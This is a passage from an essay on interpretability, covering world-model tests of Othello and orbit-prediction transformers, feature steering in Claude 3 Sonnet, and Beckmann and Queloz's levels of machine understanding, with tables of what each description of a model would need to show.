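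Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models that play Othello rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a small sample of labelled games, and examined its predictions for other games. A model that relies on the board should give the same prediction for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. Over many such datasets, it should also give different predictions for different boards. Each property gets a score, where 1 is perfect:

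| Transformer | Same prediction for the same board | Different predictions for different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Without earlier training on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| With earlier training on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

After learning to predict moves, the transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike and was worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found evidence that it grouped boards by their legal moves. All five kinds of network they tested made more similar predictions for two different boards with the same legal moves than for two with different legal moves. When they trained a model to output the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

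These results are compatible with the nearly perfect linear probes. Probes measure which information is available in a model's activations, while Vafa and colleagues measured what a model relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. A model could encode the whole board and still extrapolate mainly from the part that matters for the next move.

Random labels are also a severe test. A model that stored all 64 squares along separate directions would tend to give similar predictions for two boards that differ in one square, which would lower its second score. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways. The first score is harder to dismiss, because a model that relied only on the board should give the same predictions for two routes to the same board.

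What we can say about the board therefore depends on the description:

| Description | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A causal model with a variable for each square | The model represents who owns each square | How it works out the owner |
| A bag of local rules | The model updates squares or chooses moves by many partial rules | Whether it has a general rule for trapping discs |
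| A grouping of boards by legal moves | The model relies most on what the next move requires | Whether it still holds the rest of the board |

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network that learns to predict planets' orbits learns something like Isaac Newton's mechanics. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Newton later explained those shapes by a force that also accounts for many other motions.

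Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets every week or every six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

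In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities, and trained the network further on each. Its predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in very similar states.

They then trained the network to predict the force on a planet, first as an arrow on orbits from our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces. The predicted arrows were poor. Next they trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used an automatic search for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems:

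```
Newton's law:   force ∝ m1·m2 / r²
Sample 2:       force ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m1))
Sample 4:       force ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1)
```

Here m1 and m2 are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. The formula for sample 2 doesn't include the distance, and its largest possible value is less than twice its smallest. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

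The comparison is not entirely fair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so its positions give little information about that mass, which is part of Newton's formula. The comparison model received the mass directly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the distance between the planet and its sun is easy to work out from the positions, and three of the five formulas leave it out.

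The simulation also ignored the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough for the original task. A state that helps to continue an ellipse will carry some information about the force, since the force depends partly on the planet's position. Under Harding's conditions, the state would represent the force only if the network used that information. These experiments provide no evidence that it did. They also don't identify the states it used instead, because Vafa and colleagues studied how the network learned and did not look for variables inside it.

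The paper's summary is that the network behaves as if it applies different heuristics to different tasks. This describes behaviour, and would fit either a network that contains many separate rules or one with a compact procedure for ellipses that is of no use for predicting forces.

### Mechanisms as signs of understanding

A network could represent a great deal without understanding it, and Yetman leaves open whether networks understand what they represent. Beckmann and Queloz try to answer that question, starting from the common philosophical view that understanding means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding by what a mechanism connects.

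Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing. Anthropic researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. Other bridges activated it only weakly. When the researchers held the direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model's output identified the model as the bridge.

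State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco. It also includes tracking facts as they change, and for this Beckmann and Queloz rely on the Othello model.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a general principle. Their main example is the network that learned modular addition. They argue that its clock procedure functionally meets the main conditions that philosophers place on explanatory understanding, partly because it rests on true geometric identities and unifies many separate sums. The mechanism that continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next last time doesn't qualify because, although it is a general procedure, it doesn't connect any facts.

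One objection is that any system that predicts text well will contain states that correlate with whatever the text is about, so finding one that correlates with the bridge shows little. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the steering experiment shows that the direction has effects. But the experiment used ten times the normal maximum, which is far outside ordinary operation. It shows that the direction can control what the model writes. Showing that the model uses the direction when the conversation really is about the bridge would require swaps within the normal range.

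The modular addition example is better supported as a mechanism but more doubtful as a case of understanding. The network can't use the principle for anything else, such as checking somebody else's sum or recognising a problem about clocks. Some of the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz cite connect understanding with the ability to handle new circumstances and what-if questions, and sums left out of training are a very limited kind of new circumstance. Saying that the network has a compact, general procedure for this task conveys the finding without suggesting those wider abilities.

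Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies of ordinary addition as evidence that language models, like this network, combine waves of different frequencies. But one of those studies, by Nikankin and colleagues, treats such waves as one part of a bag of heuristics. If that description is right, most of the arithmetic in those models falls below the level of principled understanding. This is consistent with Beckmann and Queloz's wider argument, because they expect one model to combine mechanisms from different levels, sometimes on the same task. They think it would be a mistake to give a single verdict on whether the model understands.

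They also distinguish "crystallised" understanding, which training fixes in the weights, from "fluid" understanding, the ability to work out a new principle while solving a problem. Their main test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Some language models now score highly on its first version. Such a score is evidence that a model can find rules that work, but it doesn't show whether the model found one compact rule for each puzzle or combined several partial ones. A high score in arithmetic has the same limitation.

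### What "the model understands addition" would require

The claim that a model understands addition leads to different predictions depending on how we describe the model. Under a probabilistic description, the model should add ordinary numbers correctly and also handle sums whose inputs are uncertain. Suppose a prompt gives the first number as 3 with probability 0.7 and 4 with probability 0.3, and the second number is 5. The model should give 8 a probability of 0.7 and 9 a probability of 0.3. If later text reveals that the first number was 4, it should shift its probability to 9.

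The requirements below would make the sentence a claim about a mechanism, in Beckmann and Queloz's sense. Someone who thinks understanding also involves explaining one's reasons, or having conscious experience, would need further evidence, which none of these descriptions provides.

| Description | What it would need to show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | One compact procedure, with steps such as a carry, produces the answers and works for longer numbers than those in training | Accuracy falls as numbers get longer, and no single faulty step explains the errors |
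| Heuristics | Partial rules combine correctly on nearly all new sums, and there is a general reason why they do | The rules work together only on sums like those in training |
| Causal model | Swapping a carry or partial sum changes the answer as predicted, on new sums and in word problems, with the permitted mappings fixed beforehand | The same method finds made-up variables just as easily, or succeeds on an untrained network |
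| Probabilistic description | The model's probabilities follow the evidence about uncertain numbers, and replacing an internal belief changes later answers to match | The probabilities are right for ordinary sums but don't change correctly with new evidence |
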